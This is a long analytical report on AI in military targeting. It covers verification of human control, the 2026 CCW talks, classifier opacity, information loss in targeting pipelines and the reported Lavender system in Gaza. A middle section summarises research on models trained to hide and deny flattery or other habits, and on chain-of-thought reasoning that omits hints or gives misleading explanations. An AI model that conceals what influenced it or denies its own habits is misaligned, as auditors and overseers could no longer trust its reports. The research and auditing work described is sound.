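The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for technical means of verification. Altmann, who quotes this judgement, thinks his scheme avoids the most intrusive step because inspectors would never read a weapon's control software. He adds that the extra cost would be negligible because armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks.

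States would still have to register every remotely operated weapon, admit inspectors to their bases, and fit their drones with devices that a foreign organisation checks. The treaty body's database would also contain the time of every command to fire, so an enemy who stole it could learn how often a state attacks and at what hours. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a thief would find only gibberish, which is true of the hashes but not of these times.

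Mittelsteadt accepts that a determined state could get around any of these methods. He borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who considered a treaty effectively verifiable if the other parties could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. By this standard, a few falsified recordings would matter less than a secret fleet of autonomous drones. Gubrud and Altmann expected that a state would struggle to hide the development and testing of such a fleet. Their argument is less persuasive now than it was in 2013, because engineers can do much of the work in simulation.

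Altmann's scheme also has difficulty meeting Nitze's standard, because if the treaty body has to wait months for a recording, it may discover a violation only after the war is over. The scheme would work mainly as a deterrent, since commanders wouldn't know whether they would eventually be caught. Mittelsteadt considers deterrence a legitimate purpose of treaty verification, but it is a weaker protection than the one Nitze described.

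Altmann regards political will as the main problem. He notes that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing arms control. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1999 after a debate in which verification was a major issue. The US National Academies published studies of the technical questions in 2002 and 2012, and the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

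Gubrud and Altmann also point out that states regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers. But those weapons offer little military advantage and leave injuries that doctors can recognise. Autonomous weapons might offer a large advantage, and a missile does the same damage whether a person or software chose its target.

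States could try the method before they agree on a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary hold the hashes. If someone accused a state of an autonomous attack, the state could release the recording and the intermediary could confirm that it was authentic.

### The November 2026 conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, there was broad support for going beyond discussion. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in October and that a Peruvian ambassador proposed negotiations leading to a draft protocol by 2028. Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign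 counted 98 states in favor of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to the legal news service Jurist, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The 128 member states instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and will decide whether to make it binding only after it is drafted.

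The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The experts already have a draft, which they have been revising since 2024. More than 70 states had accepted it as a basis for negotiations by September, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) (the initials stand for the convention and its expert group). Even so, no treaty body that could collect hashes is likely to emerge from this process before 2028, and a voluntary agreement might never create one.

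### Whether the person understood

Suppose the operator in the earlier example saw a yellow outline around the lorry and the label "missile launcher", but the lorry was carrying irrigation pipes. Her recording has the right hash, her command came before the launch, and the video shows her hands on the controls. The treaty body would correctly conclude that the weapon was under human control, even though the label was wrong.

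It could also see that she fired 21 seconds after selecting the lorry, and that the label was on her screen throughout, but it could not tell whether she examined the lorry or simply believed the label, or whether she had any way to check. To find out, investigators would need a fuller record of how the software reached its recommendation, including material that never appeared on her screen.

Gubrud and Altmann recognised this problem. They wanted commanders to hold fire unless they had enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Few commanders who receive ranked targets from a system such as Maven could meet that standard, and the glass boxes would not show whether a commander had met it. Gubrud and Altmann also proposed that an operator perform one unmistakable action to select a target and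 another to fire. This would make an accidental attack less likely, but an operator can perform both actions without knowing what is in the lorry.

Altmann's scheme also covers only uncrewed weapons. If an artillery crew fires at coordinates that came from targeting software, the treaty body would have no recording to request.

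## Why does access to the code and the model not explain a recommendation?

An investigator who wanted to know why software labelled a lorry full of irrigation pipes a missile launcher might begin by asking for the source code, the instructions that programmers write. For some software, that would be enough. This short filter picks out possible tanks from an aircraft's radar measurements:

```
IF    length is between 6 and 8 metres
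AND   width is at least 3 metres
AND   radar reflection is strong
AND   nearest protected site is more than 500 metres away
THEN  nominate as "possible tank"
```

A reviewer can see from these lines that the program nominates a vehicle only when all four conditions are met, which is one of sixteen possible combinations. She can also see that a large bulldozer might meet all four, and that none concerns the age of the measurements. If she has the figures for a particular vehicle, she can work out exactly why the program nominated it. She cannot tell from the code whether the radar measured the width correctly or whether the list of protected sites is complete.

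Many older weapons run on IF-THEN code. In a 2026 policy paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems this way and says engineers can trace their outputs. These systems have had tragic accidents, but people could follow the program's logic afterwards. Real programs are long, however. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish software that is opaque in practice, because it is too large for anyone to work through, from software that is opaque in principle, because nobody could understand it even with unlimited time.

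### A classifier without rules

A trained classifier can do the same job without any code about length or width. It takes the radar image itself, perhaps 128 by 128 pixels, and returns a score for each type of vehicle it has learned. Its source code is short and general. The program loads the model weights, multiplies the pixel values by some of them, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats this arithmetic through many layers, then reports the label with the highest score. The same code would classify photographs of birds if it loaded different weights.

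The information the model uses to tell tanks from bulldozers is therefore in its weights. ConvNeXt-Small, an image model of modest size, has about 50 million of them. Reading one per second without a break would take more than a year and a half, and no single weight represents a feature such as a turret. Wood and Rebera add that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone could finish reviewing the old one.

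Tests on this model show how much a classifier's behaviour can differ from what its users assume. Shaya (2026) trained it on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank and a bulldozer, and reported the results in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* The model labelled 99 percent of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground around where the vehicle had been, and retrained the model. It still named the right vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

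A version of the model that was given only the vehicle did almost as well as the original, so this does not prove that the original relied on the ground. But Shaya cites an earlier experiment in which Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from the images they gave to a classifier they had already trained, and its accuracy fell from 98 percent to 33 percent. In a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, Shaya's model scored 97 percent on images from the places in its training data and 23 percent on images from new places. A version given only the vehicles scored 31 percent in the new places, so the background had lowered the full model's accuracy there. The code contains no mention of grass, so a reviewer could not have discovered this effect by reading it.

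### Highlighting parts of an image

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's score. One method, RISE, repeatedly covers random patches of the image and records the score each time. It gives the strongest colour to the areas that lower the score most when covered. RISE needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Another method, Grad-CAM, uses the model's internal signals to calculate how strongly each area influenced the score.

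*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes how a heatmap might help a submarine officer identify a vessel seen through the periscope. The software gives 28 percent to "training ship", a fairly civilian category, and 20 percent to "patrol boat", a military one. The heatmap for "patrol boat" highlights something at the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat.

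The heatmap directed the officer's attention to the right place, but the officer supplied the explanation. The model may have responded to the harpoon's shape, brightness or position on the deck, and the coloured patch would look the same in each case. The picture was also chosen to illustrate the white paper's proposal, so it is not evidence of how often heatmaps help.

Researchers call a heatmap faithful if it marks every area that substantially influenced the output and no others. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews several discouraging attempts to test this. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods could produce much the same map even when the model's weights changed. Hooker and colleagues deleted the areas that heatmaps ranked highest, retrained the models, and found several methods little better than a random ranking. Other researchers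 then showed that the deletion test can mislead, because filling the deleted area with a fixed colour creates an image unlike anything the model has seen. Altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can also change the map.

Newer models have the same problem. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 highlighting methods on 10 model designs and found that no earlier method was reliable across all families of vision transformer, a common modern design. The ship classifier in the submarine example is also a transformer. *HiLRP* also found that one measure of faithfulness was indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be calculated.

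Heatmaps can still give an auditor something to investigate. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM on a classifier that was 97.6 percent accurate on MSTAR, and the maps suggested that it relied on the ground to identify six of the ten vehicles. Experiments that removed the ground or the vehicle support this. Without them, an auditor would have had no good reason to trust the maps over the accuracy figure.

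### Confidence scores

People naturally read a score of 90 percent as a nine-in-ten chance that the label is right, which is correct only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its labels are right as often as its scores imply. To check this, an auditor might take 200 detections with scores of about 90 percent and find out what was at each location. If 180 of the labels were right, the detector is calibrated at that level. If only 120 were right, the scores are 30 percentage points too high, and engineers can correct them. The auditor would then repeat the check for scores of about 80 percent, 70 percent and so on.

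The correction is valid only for conditions like those in which she collected the detections. Shaya's second classifier was right about 97 percent of the time on its original scenes. If engineers had calibrated it on those scenes and its scores had stayed as high on new ones, it would have displayed 97 percent confidence while being right about 23 percent of the time. ARI warns that when a military uses a targeting model outside the environment it was trained for, the model will produce wrong outputs with high confidence, and neither the operator nor the software will be able to flag them at the time.

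HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB are more hopeful. They suppose that the ship classifier was never trained on whaling boats, and point out that its low scores alerted the officer. But the scores from this type of classifier normally add up to 100 percent across the labels it was trained on. If an object fits none of those labels, the classifier may give each one a low score, as it did with the whaling boat, or give one wrong label a score near 100 percent.

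Even a well-calibrated score does not explain the label beside it. A commander who sees a score of 90 percent can expect about one in ten labels with that score to be wrong, but cannot tell from the score whether this label is wrong.

### Features inside the model

When a model processes an image or a sentence, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers who have the model's weights can record these numbers and look for patterns, called features, that match something recognisable, such as wheels or wet grass. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large catalogue. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. They can check the name by strengthening or weakening the feature and seeing whether the output changes as expected.

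Tracing a model's internal computation can uncover a process that nobody would have guessed from the output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the way a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. Some features calculated the sum, while others worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, but did not mention the lookup table.

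It takes expert effort to trace even a two-digit sum, and a target recommendation may depend on thousands of reports and images. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools for examining a model's internals help answer the broader question of whether anything is wrong with the model. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 undesirable habits, such as flattery, and to deny it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the habit in 35.5 percent of its attempts. With a tool that generated many varied prompts, it succeeded in up to 58 percent.

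The tools that read or altered the models' internals helped less. On one group of models they raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent, and on others they made no difference or lowered it. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group. Some failures occurred because the investigator had the evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion, so a more capable one might do better with the same tools. For now, an auditor should assume that inspecting a model can miss hidden behaviour.

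### The reasoning that language models write

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The steps often improve the answer, and because they are in ordinary language, readers easily assume they describe how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent research papers on the technique and estimated that 22 percent depended on this assumption for their main method or a safety argument. Of the 37 papers on autonomous systems, 14 did.

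Researchers have often tested the assumption by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, add a remark such as "the answer is C", and select the cases in which the hint changed the answer. If the written reasoning never mentions the hint, it has left out something that affected the answer. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, about 39 percent. They also note a criticism that such tests can overstate the problem.

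More recent experiments show that what an auditor finds depends on which text they read. Some models write a private chain of thought before the answer shown to the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave misleading hints to 12 models and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared only in the private reasoning in 55 percent of these cases, in both texts in 32 percent, and in neither in 12 percent. An auditor who read only the text shown to the user would have missed most of these influences. Young used a keyword search, which is a rough method, and reports that the choice of method alone can shift such figures by up to 30 percentage points.

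Whether a model records its reasons also depends on where its information comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models clues to a user's preferences, such as the user's politics, and looked at answers that matched those preferences. All 15 were less likely to record that they had tailored the answer when the clue came from a software tool, such as an email search, than when the same words appeared in the user's message. They were also less likely to record it when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. This is worrying because a language model in a decision-support system gets much of its information from databases and other software, although an experiment on political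 preferences does not show how models treat radar reports.

A model's written reasoning may have had little to do with its answer, even when it mentions the right facts. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini inserted errors into the written steps of eleven leading models, such as a changed fact or a reversed logical step. In roughly a fifth of trials, the answer stayed the same, although the model could repeat the altered reasoning when asked. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), most models that gave opposite answers to the same question wrote very similar steps both times and changed only the final attribution.

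A reader also cannot easily tell which steps in a model's written reasoning affected its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small models solve mathematics problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to see how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The two sentences looked equally important, but the first left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 percent. AI judges that read the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible.

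The best evidence in favour of written explanations comes from a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models for decisions, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and changed up to two details in most of the cases. Other models then had to predict the new decision, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

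gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the gain would be 6 ÷ 20, or 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same decision, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that its own explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider lacks.

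But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled every model that used them to make a prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to have a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It said its principle was to avoid taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to have the car swerve and kill the men. An auditor who read only the first explanation would have thought the rule treated men and women equally.

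A model's written explanation therefore helps somewhat in predicting what the model will do, which is one reason to keep it as a record. But it is weak evidence of why the model made a particular recommendation, because a minority of explanations are misleading and an auditor cannot tell from the text which ones.

### What each kind of access allows

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of access an auditor can have. "Black-box" access allows only queries, "white-box" access covers the weights and internal signals, and "outside-the-box" access covers training data, documents and the developer's own test results. An auditor of a vehicle classifier like Shaya's might use them as follows.

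| Access | What the auditor can do | What she might find |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Submit chosen images and compare the outputs | Accuracy collapses when she erases the ground |
| Model weights | Record activations, calculate which small changes to an image would fool the model, train it further | Some features respond to terrain, and a few altered pixels turn a lorry into a tank |
| Training data and documents | Examine the images, labels, design decisions and earlier tests | The developer collected every image of a tank in the same field |

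*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit because they provide concrete evidence of how the particular system behaves, which is an advantage over a heatmap or a written justification. But queries can reveal a failure much more easily than they can show that none exists. The number of possible 128-by-128 images with 256 levels of brightness has more than 39,000 digits, and an auditor will try a few thousand of them. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

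An auditor who has the model's weights can search for failures much more efficiently, and can sometimes find evidence that a type of failure is unlikely. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If nobody can work out the user's politics from the model's activations, the model probably does not use that information. The auditor could test in the same way whether a model uses the ground around a vehicle. The owner would not have to hand over a copy of the weights, because she could run her analyses on the owner's computers.

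An auditor may find a plausible cause fastest by looking at the training data and documents. The images in MSTAR come from a single grass field, and an auditor who knew this would suspect the background before she ran any test. She could repeat Belloni's experiment with queries alone, but she would need the data to repeat Shaya's, which involved retraining the model on images without vehicles.

An auditor trying to explain the mistake about the lorry would do best to combine all three kinds of access. Suppose she finds that nearly every long, ribbed load in the training images was a missile launcher. She could then erase the pipes from the image of the lorry, submit it again and see whether the label changes. She could also use the weights to check whether the same features respond to pipes and to launch tubes. If the results agreed, she would have good evidence for a cause that a commander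 could understand. However, few people outside the developer are likely to have all three kinds of access, and an auditor would have to repeat the work for each recommendation.

### Can good tests replace an explanation?

Some people argue that a system that performs well in tests does not need an explanation. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials have shown that it helps, although nobody fully understands how it works. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues similarly that handlers can work responsibly with dogs whose reasoning they cannot inspect, and that soldiers should begin by treating opaque software in a similar way. Wood and Rebera think that people with sound judgement and basic knowledge of what a system can do may use it well without knowing how it reaches its outputs.

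This position is reasonable for many tasks. If software forecasts which engines will fail, a mechanic can open the engine and check the forecast, and a good record over several years would justify relying on the software. Insisting on explanations could even do harm if it led an army to choose a less accurate system that merely produced persuasive reasons.

The comparison with medicine is weaker in war because the enemy can study the system and try to defeat it. ARI mentions false training data and inputs designed to cause errors, and an army can also change how it hides its vehicles. *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on opaque AI and the law of armed conflict, argues that militaries need automation most in complex, changing and hostile surroundings, and that these conditions push developers towards opaque models. If so, the models that are hardest to explain will tend to be used where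 earlier test results are least informative.

A drug's ingredients also stay the same after the trials, and a dog and its handler may work together for years, but developers can replace a model's weights overnight, and the new version may fail in ways the old one did not. Doctors can follow their patients and report side effects, while an army often never learns who was in the building it hit. A patient can usually weigh the possible benefit and refuse the drug, but a family living beside a suspected depot bears the risk with no benefit and no choice.

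The attacker also has a legal duty to verify each target. A 95 percent success rate across a thousand earlier cases is relevant to that duty but does not fulfil it. *Algorithmic fog of war* concludes that weapons with fully opaque AI could violate the law of armed conflict, although no rule bans opacity as such. The article is mainly about physical weapons and leaves aside purely digital systems that support tactical decisions, where a person may be able to verify the target by other means. Wood separates trust in a system's performance from moral trust, noting that a system could reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without taking account of the civilians beside them.

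Wood and Rebera's own example depends on those other means. Software flags an unarmed man as a threat for reasons nobody could have predicted. A guard looks at the video, sees that the man has no weapon, and takes no action. The guard does not need to know why the software made the mistake, but does need the video, because a label and a score alone would give the guard no way to check the result.

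## What information is lost before a recommendation reaches the operator?

An officer working through a ranked list of targets may have only a label, a score and a mark on a map, because software has already replaced the images and reports. The officer may then be unable to tell that a man has no weapon, which a guard watching him on video could see. Any system that handles thousands of images a day has to simplify them, but this does harm when the officer, or a later program, needs a detail that an earlier program dropped.

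### One lorry, from pixels to target package

Suppose a satellite photographs the lorry full of irrigation pipes at 9:40 on a hazy morning. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a lorry 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide fills about 40 by 8 pixels, and the pipes appear as a few pale stripes.

The detection software finds an object and passes on its outline, but no record of the haze in the image. The next program therefore treats a blurred outline like a sharp one.

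Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.71 to "missile launcher", 0.24 to "flatbed lorry" and 0.05 to everything else. The system keeps only the top label, so later programs have no record that the second most likely answer was harmless.

**Track.** At 11:15 a drone films a similar lorry six kilometres to the south. Tracking software joins the two sightings because the size, colour and direction fit. The lorry then disappears under trees, and three minutes later the software resumes the track with a lorry that comes out the other side. The map shows one unbroken line. The software may have joined sightings of two or even three lorries, but the next program treats the line as the path of a single vehicle.

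**Database entry.** The database now lists a missile launcher, last seen at 11:32. That time belongs to the latest position, but the "missile launcher" label still comes from the hazy picture taken almost two hours earlier. An analyst who looked at that picture wrote "load could be pipes" in a comments field that the ranking software does not read.

The ranking software combines the label, a route that passes a suspected launch site, and two intelligence reports into a priority score of 86 out of 100. A possible launcher close to friendly troops and a definite one far away might both score 86, so the operator can't tell from the score alone how certain the identification is or how close the launcher is to friendly troops.

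**Rank.** The lorry ranks third out of 40 targets. Its rank does not show whether it scored one point or ten points below the second target, or whether it would have ranked twentieth on a busier day.

The officer who must approve the strike receives a target package with coordinates, a picture, a proposed weapon and an estimate of the harm to civilians. The picture is the sharpest frame from the drone, but its angle hides the load. The estimate assumes that the vehicle is correctly labeled as a launcher and that its crew are therefore soldiers, so it counts nobody in the cab as a civilian.

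Errors can accumulate across these steps even though each step is reasonable by itself. If a recommendation depends on six steps that are each right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all six will be right only about 74 percent of the time.

Many of these steps used to have a person between them. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study by Arthur Holland Michel of computing in military decisions, warns that a system which merges the steps can leave a person able only to approve or reject a finished plan. That person then has to make one judgement about whether to trust the system, and the judgement gets harder with each step the system has taken over.

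The ICRC also gives an example of a merged output. An older system might report that a vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle. A newer one might report 85 percent confidence that it is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommend long-range artillery. This output combines at least four claims: that the vehicle is a tank, that it belongs to the enemy, that it is dangerous, and that artillery is the best response. The operator cannot tell which of them the 85 percent refers to.

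### When 0.71 and 0.99 look the same

The lorry entered the database because its score of 0.71 was above the threshold of 0.70. A launcher that the classifier scored at 0.99 would also enter, and the map would show both as the same red diamond.

Suppose a calibrated classifier puts 100 red diamonds on a map, 50 with a score of 0.71 and 50 with a score of 0.99. About 15 of the diamonds will be wrong, nearly all of them in the lower-scoring group. An officer who could see the scores would check that group first, but if all the diamonds look alike, she has to check all 100 to find the same mistakes.

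An object that scored 0.69 is below the threshold and does not appear, so its part of the map looks the same as an empty field. When the software is marking weapons, this is often the safer error, because a high threshold protects civilians from being marked as targets. But the same software may also mark people who could be hurt, and then a high threshold endangers them. If "group of people" beside the lorry scores 0.69, the officer sees nobody there on the map.

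The choice of threshold depends on how many false alarms an army will accept to avoid missing a real launcher. A commander should make that choice, but once an engineer has entered the number in a settings file, the map doesn't show what it is or when it last changed.

### Two reports, or one report twice

Two intelligence reports helped the lorry to its priority score. How much they should count depends on where they came from.

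Suppose that one lorry in ten on this road is a missile launcher. The odds that this one is a launcher are then 1 to 9. A report arrives from an informer who says he saw a launcher. Reports like his are nine times as likely when the vehicle is a launcher as when it is not, so the report multiplies the odds by nine. A second report of the same quality multiplies them by nine again:

| | Odds | Probability |
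|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 1 to 9 | 10 percent |
| After one report | 9 to 9 | 50 percent |
| After two independent reports | 81 to 9 | 90 percent |

But suppose the informer also spoke to an allied intelligence service, which filed its own report. The database now holds two documents with different dates and reference numbers, but both depend on what one man saw. The second report adds no evidence, so the correct probability is 50 percent. If a third agency copied the story and the software counted all three reports as independent, it would calculate a probability of almost 99 percent.

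Reports often overlap only in part, for instance when two informers have talked to each other, and the right answer then lies somewhere between 50 and 90 percent. The software can correct for the overlap only if each report includes its provenance, a record of where the information came from, when it was collected and what has happened to it since. A summary that leaves out the sources removes the only evidence that the reports overlap.

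A system can also treat its own output as new evidence. An intelligence officer may see the red diamond on the map and mention a launcher in her daily summary. If the ranking software reads that summary, it may count the summary as confirmation of the diamond.

### What "90 percent accurate" can mean

Accuracy figures lose information too. Someone who describes a system that flags enemy fighters as 90 percent accurate may mean that nine out of ten people it flags are fighters, or that it correctly classifies 90 percent of fighters (its sensitivity) and 90 percent of everyone else (its specificity). In the second case, most of the people it flags can still be civilians.

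Take a town of 10,000 people in which 1 percent are fighters, and a system with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 people the system flags, about 8 percent, are fighters. The system wrongly flags a small share of civilians, but there are so many civilians that these errors outnumber the fighters it finds. If half the town were fighters, 90 percent of the people the same system flagged would be fighters. Accuracy in a test on equal numbers of fighters and civilians is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a list drawn from a whole population.

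### Lavender

The most detailed public account of such a list concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israel-based +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. People rated above a threshold became potential targets. At its peak the list had 37,000 names, about 1.6 percent of the population.

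A rating replaces everything the military has recorded about a person with one number. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine", though it does not name Lavender. Its examples of what might raise a rating include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing address often. Such behaviour means something different in war. After Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza in October 2023, a change of address was hardly suspicious.

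The rating at which a person became a target reportedly varied from day to day. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". A man whose rating had not changed could therefore become a target simply because there were too few others. B. also said that when the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to bring up police officers and civil defence workers.

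According to Abraham's sources, the military approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found it 90 percent accurate. The staff drew their sample from people Lavender had already selected, so the calculation for the imaginary town does not apply, and about nine in ten of the people selected should have been correctly identified. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would still include about 3,700 mistakes.

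The sample of 300 names was probably large enough, since chance alone would usually move the result by no more than about three percentage points. A more serious problem is that it is unclear what the staff counted as correct. Abraham describes the standard once as affiliation with Hamas and once as membership of its military wing, which are very different because Hamas also governed Gaza. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted civil defence workers as correct identifications.

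The check also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. Suppose a list has 27,000 names, 90 percent of them correct. An officer then lowers the threshold, which adds 10,000 people with weaker ratings, of whom 60 percent are correct. Accuracy over the whole list drops to 82 percent, and the number of mistakes rises from 2,700 to 6,700. Nothing on the list would show that the original 90 percent figure no longer applied.

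Outsiders do not know exactly how Lavender was trained. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200 and believes it describes Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. The software in the presentation is trained on people labelled as militants and a much larger unlabelled group. If nobody has confirmed who in the unlabelled group is a civilian, the training data cannot show how often the software flags civilians. An article from the Lieber Institute at West Point instead describes ordinary supervised learning, in which every example is labelled.

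Abraham's sources said Lavender's typical mistakes included flagging relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Someone who read the underlying messages might have noticed such a mistake, but officers reportedly did not have to read them. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. At that rate, a single officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. On this account, the raw intelligence still existed, but the military had decided that officers could approve a target without reading it.

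### Phones, buildings and a coloured map

After Lavender marked a person, the "Where's Daddy?" system tracked that person's phone as a stand-in for the person. People in a war lose their phones or lend them to relatives, and Human Rights Watch concludes that phone location is not accurate enough to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. Abraham reports that the military several times bombed a house when the intended target was not inside.

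The Israeli military also used phone data to monitor whether civilians had left northern Gaza. Journalists saw a map divided into 620 blocks, each coloured to show how many of its residents had left. But Israel had cut the power lines into Gaza, and the fighting had badly damaged the phone network. A block full of people who couldn't charge their phones or connect to the network could look much like an empty one.

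In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found a file that the military had apparently put online by mistake. Its population figures for the same 620 blocks matched census data about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the file for. If the file contributed to the map, an officer could not have told from a block's colour that some of the data behind it was a decade out of date.

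Less is public about the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures. The military says the system identifies targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Human Rights Watch thinks it probably learns in the same way as Lavender. Its categories reportedly include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to create a shock. A single list can therefore include both a rocket store and a family's flat, and calling both "targets" hides a difference that matters a great deal in law.

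### How good is the evidence?

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military may attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and that officers assess the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike.

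The denial of any prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, which described machine learning "for finding new terrorists". Abraham obtained footage of the talk, in which the officer also said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and added that people make the final decisions. This is evidence from the military itself that Unit 8200 had a tool with scores and a threshold, though the officer did not call it Lavender.

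How officers used the scores in this war is much less certain. In its reply, the military describes what its directives require, while the unnamed officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if staff under pressure skipped a required check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by a British defence institute, notes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems.

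The Guardian received the officers' accounts from +972, and Fortune (2024) and Common Dreams then reported on the investigation. The four outlets' coverage is therefore not independent confirmation of the claims about 20 seconds and 90 percent, which depend on the same small group of people.

*'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a later documentary, draws on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. It adds witnesses, although Abraham was again one of the interviewers and some of the testimony had already appeared in his articles. One officer said that in hundreds of cases he had known in real time that a family was at home, with a television on or a baby crying, and had then cleared the strike. A better display would not have changed those decisions, because he already knew the family was there.

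### The case for summarising

Military staffs summarised information long before they had computers. A pin marking a battalion on a paper map does not show which scout reported the battalion, how far away he was or whether a colleague disagreed. Commanders could not work without such summaries. The law of war requires commanders to consider the information available to them, and the ICRC accepts that well-designed software may help them do so.

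People also distort what they pass on. B., the officer who described the moving threshold, told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Grief can distort a soldier's judgment, but a machine that learned from labels chosen by angry or careless people would reproduce their choices.

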